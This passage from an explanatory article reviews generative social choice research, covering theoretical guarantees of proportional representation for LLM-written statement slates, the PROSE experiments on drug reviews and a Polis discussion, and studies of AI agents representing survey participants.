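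The last row of the table comes from a search for violations of BJR. For each slate, the team looked for the largest group that would have a BJR objection in favor of a statement on the other slate, ignoring the minimum group size. For the Process 1 slate, the largest group was five people who felt "exceptionally" represented by the call for a complete ban. For the single-prompt slate, it was nine people who felt that way about one of the pro-choice statements. A violation requires at least 20 people, so the search found none. This does not show that either slate satisfies BJR, because the search considered only the five statements on the other slate, while BJR covers every statement that anyone could write.

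The single prompt was also written for a different goal. It called for "five different beliefs", each as widely acceptable as possible, but did not specify that each should represent a fifth of the participants. Nothing in these instructions calls for three similar pro-choice statements, even if 60% of the sample is pro-choice. A prompt that explained proportional representation might have closed some or all of the gap.

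### Newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the error rates from these surveys are a poor guide to how well the same queries could work now. Boehmer and colleagues later used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but on drug reviews and a Polis discussion. Blair and colleagues reused the survey data without producing new slates. A stronger model should predict ratings and write statements better, but it should also do better with a single prompt, which already performed nearly as well in 2024. The public data are not enough to determine which approach would improve more, because participants in the validation samples rated only the old statements, and a new group of people would have to rate any new slate.

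## How the guarantee changes when the language model is limited or wrong

Process 1 is guaranteed to satisfy BJR only if the language model can read everyone's opinions at once and answers every query perfectly. Fish and colleagues also analyzed the case where a query can cover only some participants, and Boehmer and colleagues analyzed the case where the answers contain errors.

### Queries that can't cover everyone

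A generative query has to include enough information about each person to predict their reaction to any statement. This easily takes hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per person, and GPT-4o can take in only 128,000 at a time.

Fish and colleagues proved that if each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, no algorithm can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. With 100 people and five statements, this limit is 16. Suppose everyone approves one popular statement, and every possible group of up to 16 people also has a narrow statement that only its members approve. Each query can then return its group's narrow statement instead of the popular one, because everyone in the group approves both. The slate may therefore contain only narrow statements, and five of those satisfy at most 80 people. At least 20 people approve nothing on the slate, although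 20 are enough to deserve a statement and they all approve the popular one.

Queries that cover 20 people are enough for the guarantee in principle, because an algorithm can try every possible group of 20 and keep the best answer. But 100 people form about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. The clustering in the abortion survey avoids this search by trying only a few groups, which may work well but has not been proven to preserve the guarantee.

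For longer slates, even fairly large queries can leave an algorithm with an impossible search. If each query covers an eighth of the population, an algorithm needs at least (2/k) × e^(n/12k) queries to guarantee BJR. With 10,000 people and ten statements, a query could cover 1,250 people, more than the 1,000 who deserve a statement, but the algorithm would still need about 3 × 10³⁵ queries. (For a slate of five this result adds nothing, because the first limit already rules out queries of that size.)

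The proof randomly divides the population into camps, in this example five of about 2,000 people, each with a statement that all its members approve. Every possible group of 500 people also has a narrow statement. A query about 1,250 people includes only about 250 from each camp, so it returns a narrow statement that 500 of them approve. To find a camp's statement, the algorithm would have to happen to query a group with twice the usual number of people from that camp.

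### Structure in people's opinions

Both proofs rely on a population in which any group, however mixed, has a statement that its members like and nobody else does. Fish and colleagues consider this implausible and use the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory, to describe more realistic populations. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group whose opinions are so unrelated that, for every subset of the group, some statement reaches some rating level with everyone in that subset and nobody else in the group.

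For example, suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and a person's rating of a statement depends only on how close it is to them. With two people, different statements can please only the first, only the second, both or neither. With three, no statement can please the two outer people without also pleasing the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2. If opinions vary along three such lines, say social, economic and religious, the VC dimension is 4.

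When the VC dimension is finite, random sampling restores the guarantee with high probability. For a slate of five, the modified algorithm, Process 2, repeats these steps five times:

1. Draw a random sample of the population and set aside anyone who already has a statement.
2. Among the rest, use a generative query to find the statement that a number of people equal to 19% of the full sample would rate as highly as possible.
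3. Use discriminative queries to find the people without a statement who rate it highest, and remove a number equal to 18% of the population.

In a large enough sample, support for every possible statement is within one percentage point of its level in the population. A group of 20% therefore makes up at least 19% of the sample, and the query finds a statement at least as good as the one the group wants. At least 18% of the population will rate that statement as highly as the group rates the one it wants. After five rounds only about 10% of people remain, so every group of 20% has lost a member in some round, and the argument for Process 1 applies again.

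The sample size does not depend on the size of the population, but it is very large. It is proportional to k⁴ × (d + ln(k/p)), where k is the number of statements, d is the VC dimension and p is the acceptable probability of failure. For five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, this is 625 × 19.4, or about 12,000 people, times a constant that the paper doesn't state. At 200 tokens per person, the sample would take up 2.4 million tokens even if the constant were 1.

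The constant must be far larger, because intermediate steps in the proof require a sample of more than ten million people in this example. Process 2 queries everyone if the population is less than twice the required sample, so the theorem as proved does not reduce the number of people queried in populations under 20 million. Much smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem does not show how small they can be.

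### Slates with a word limit

Boehmer and colleagues allowed for errors and replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit of B words for the whole slate. Each participant controls an equal share of the words. With 80 participants and 160 words, everyone controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs the support of ten people.

Cost-balanced justified representation (cBJR) assigns each statement a number of people proportional to its length. To object in favor of a statement a that is c(a) words long, a group needs at least c(a) × n/B members, rounded up. The condition otherwise works like BJR.

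If nine out of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, giving each side one short statement would be misleading. Here, cBJR requires the majority's view to take up nine tenths of the words.

The algorithm starts at the highest rating level and uses a generative query to look for a statement, within a given length, that as many people as possible rate at that level. Longer statements need more supporters. If the statement has enough for its length, the algorithm adds it to the slate and removes the required number of supporters from the pool. If it finds no statement of any length with enough supporters, it moves down a level. The number of statements therefore depends on people's opinions, and nobody has to choose it in advance.

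### Errors in the answers

Four parameters describe how wrong the answers may be:

| Parameter | Query | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| β | Discriminative | A predicted rating is off by at most β levels |
| δ | Generative | Supporters may rate the statement up to δ levels below the requested level |
| γ | Generative | The statement has at least a fraction γ of the support that the best one would have |
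| μ | Generative | The search may miss statements longer than a fraction μ of the word limit |

The last parameter is there because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

Boehmer and colleagues proved that a thorough version of the algorithm, which tries every length and repeats the search at all higher rating levels, satisfies (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR. The first number is how many levels worse off the members of a group may be before they can object, and the second is how many times larger than normal the group must be. The rating error β counts twice because the algorithm may underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one it assigns them. The algorithm doesn't require the size of any error as an input.

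If β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8, the guarantee covers only groups about 1.56 times the normal size whose members are all more than three levels worse off. For a 20-word statement in the example above, the group must have 16 people instead of ten. If all 16 would rate that statement 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, exact cBJR ensures that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 5 or higher, but the approximate version guarantees only a rating of 2 or higher. If they would all rate it 4, the approximate version guarantees nothing beyond the minimum rating of 1.

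Boehmer and colleagues proved that, for any β and δ, no algorithm can ensure a smaller rating loss than the 2β + δ in this guarantee, even if all statements have the same length. A better algorithm might slightly improve the group-size factor. For a slate of ten statements with these values of γ and μ, they showed that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.39, and the gap between this bound and 1.56 shrinks as slates get longer.

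To apply the theorem to a real model, researchers would need limits that hold for every participant and every statement, but the surveys measured only averages. The abortion survey's average error of 0.93 levels could include some errors of three levels, and on its scale from 0 to 6, the theorem guarantees nothing once β reaches 3. The algorithm also searches for statements with high predicted ratings, so it may favor those that the model overrates. Researchers cannot measure γ directly because they do not know what the best possible statement is.

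The theorem describes the worst case, and typical results may be much better. Boehmer and colleagues simulated populations of 60 people with random opinions on five issues, which let them compute perfect answers and then add errors. With perfect answers, the thorough algorithm did not violate exact cBJR in any of 100 populations. Moderate errors made violations common. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the algorithm violated exact cBJR in 45 populations, and with β = δ = 2 and γ = μ = 0.7, it did so in all 100. On average, the violations were much less severe than the theorem allows.

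### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues implemented the algorithm as the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE), which needs only a word limit and some text from each person. It uses GPT-4o for both queries. Because GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements, PROSE scores how much a person would agree with a statement, then subtracts up to one point if the statement leaves out details the person mentioned. As in the abortion survey, it writes candidate statements for groups of like-minded people. To save money, it tries at most 17 lengths, so the theorem for the thorough algorithm does not strictly apply to PROSE.

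The researchers tested PROSE on four datasets. Two contained reviews of a birth control pill and one contained reviews of an obesity drug, each with 80 online reviews and a limit of 160 words. They chose reviews with a range of star ratings because more than 70% of the original obesity reviews gave the drug 9 or 10 out of 10. The fourth dataset came from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For this one, they selected 41 participants with overlapping suggestions and set a limit of 164 words.

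The experiments compared PROSE with four alternatives. Two used a single GPT-4o prompt to request a proportional slate. One of these prompts included everyone's text, and the other included only the topic. The third alternative grouped people by embeddings and wrote a statement for each cluster. The fourth was a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length. The table gives the mean score, from 1 to 6, for people's assigned statements, followed by the share of test statements that revealed a cBJR violation.

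| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements, any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
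| Prompt with topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had a higher mean score in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The two exceptions were on the obesity drug, where PROSE did not score significantly higher than the five-statement version or the prompt that contained no reviews.

GPT-4o, rather than people, scored these slates, using a different prompt that had it reason step by step about how well a statement captured a person's views. The researchers checked this method against real Polis votes and found that 84% of 51 users had higher average scores for comments they had voted for than for those they had voted against. This is decent evidence that the scores track opinions, but any preference GPT-4o has for certain kinds of statement could affect both the slates and the scores. The comparison also put PROSE at a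 disadvantage, because the researchers used the scores to find the best assignment for the two single-prompt slates but kept PROSE's original assignment. They estimate that reassigning people would have raised PROSE's mean by about 15%.

The violation rates are harder to interpret because all the test statements came from PROSE's own runs. They had been available to PROSE when it built its slates but not to the other methods, which probably made PROSE look better. Even so, 5% to 19% of the statements revealed violations in PROSE's slates. A single violation breaks cBJR, so according to these scores none of the four slates satisfied it with the assignment PROSE had made.

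The slates also read rather oddly. One of the birth control slates has 14 statements, of which two are almost identical descriptions of side effects that fade and another is just the word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain that short statements for small groups often qualify first. By the time the algorithm reaches the level at which a longer statement could unite a larger group, it has already removed some of that statement's supporters from the pool.

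### Checking the slate

Boehmer and colleagues say their work should at most inform decisions, and they warn of three risks. The model may misjudge people with certain views, or write too many or too few statements from a particular perspective. Nobody can fully explain the model's outputs, even though the voting algorithm is transparent. Participants might also write their comments to manipulate the model.

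For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify" by having participants vote on the finished slate and on statements written by other participants. The organizers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise they could run the process again, or choose a slate that satisfies BJR among the statements people had voted on. The result would then be no worse than that of an ordinary vote on participants' comments, however badly the model performed.

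This is a good safeguard because it relies on real votes, but neither survey tried it, and it gives up some of the method's advantages. It checks only statements that participants wrote, not every possible one. A complete check would also take about 10,000 ratings if 100 people each wrote one statement. With thousands of participants, most of the votes would be missing, which is the problem Halpern and colleagues faced on Polis.

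Verifying a slate doesn't settle how much authority it should have. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss generative social choice alongside polls, Polis and the Habermas machine. They argue that a population has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. In their view, each method produces a reasonable but fallible representation, which people should use as a guide and not as a binding decision. They value these tools for discovering hidden agreement and helping people understand one another, but warn against relying on them too much or using them to justify decisions after the fact.

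They also distinguish between reflecting what people think and helping them think it over. Most of these methods do the first but give participants little chance to reconsider. The same is true of the two surveys, which involved no discussion. BJR concerns the ratings people would give now, which may differ from the ratings they would give after a discussion. Simulating the discussion with a model may not fill this gap. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers built 498 AI agents from the survey records of participants in a South Korean deliberation on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

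### Being represented by a model

Those agents were based on facts such as age, occupation and party. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found a similar weakness when models answered surveys in place of real people. Given people's demographic details, the models understated or even reversed differences in attitudes between groups, especially religious and ethnic groups. But in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), two recent Claude models got the direction of roughly 80% of group differences right. Models may also contain more accurate information about opinions than their answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found that models' internal states matched the opinions of 22 demographic groups much better than their outputs did.

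These findings have limited relevance to generative social choice. A model that answers for a demographic group has to guess opinions from a label. The discriminative query uses a person's own answers, so someone whose views are unusual for their religion or age can say so. The model is more likely to misjudge someone whose answers are short or don't mention the issue, because it may then fall back on assumptions about people who write that way.

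A more direct concern is that accuracy may differ between groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models predicted preferences more accurately for participants who were younger, liberal or more educated. If the same is true of predicted ratings, the BJR guarantee would be weaker for older, conservative and less educated participants, and good average accuracy could hide this.

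People may also object to being represented by a model. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 US participants try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model, and most participants preferred taking part themselves.

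Generative social choice is closest to the third option, since participants give their opinions once and a model does the rest. However, the study did not test a slate or a voting rule, or compare agents with a discussion among people. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to imagine such a discussion. They rated having an agent about as fair as taking part themselves, but changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 when they had an agent.

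Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, and how accurate they thought it was explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between having an agent and taking part themselves. If this also holds for slates, better predictions would protect people's share of the result but wouldn't make them much happier about being left out of the discussion.
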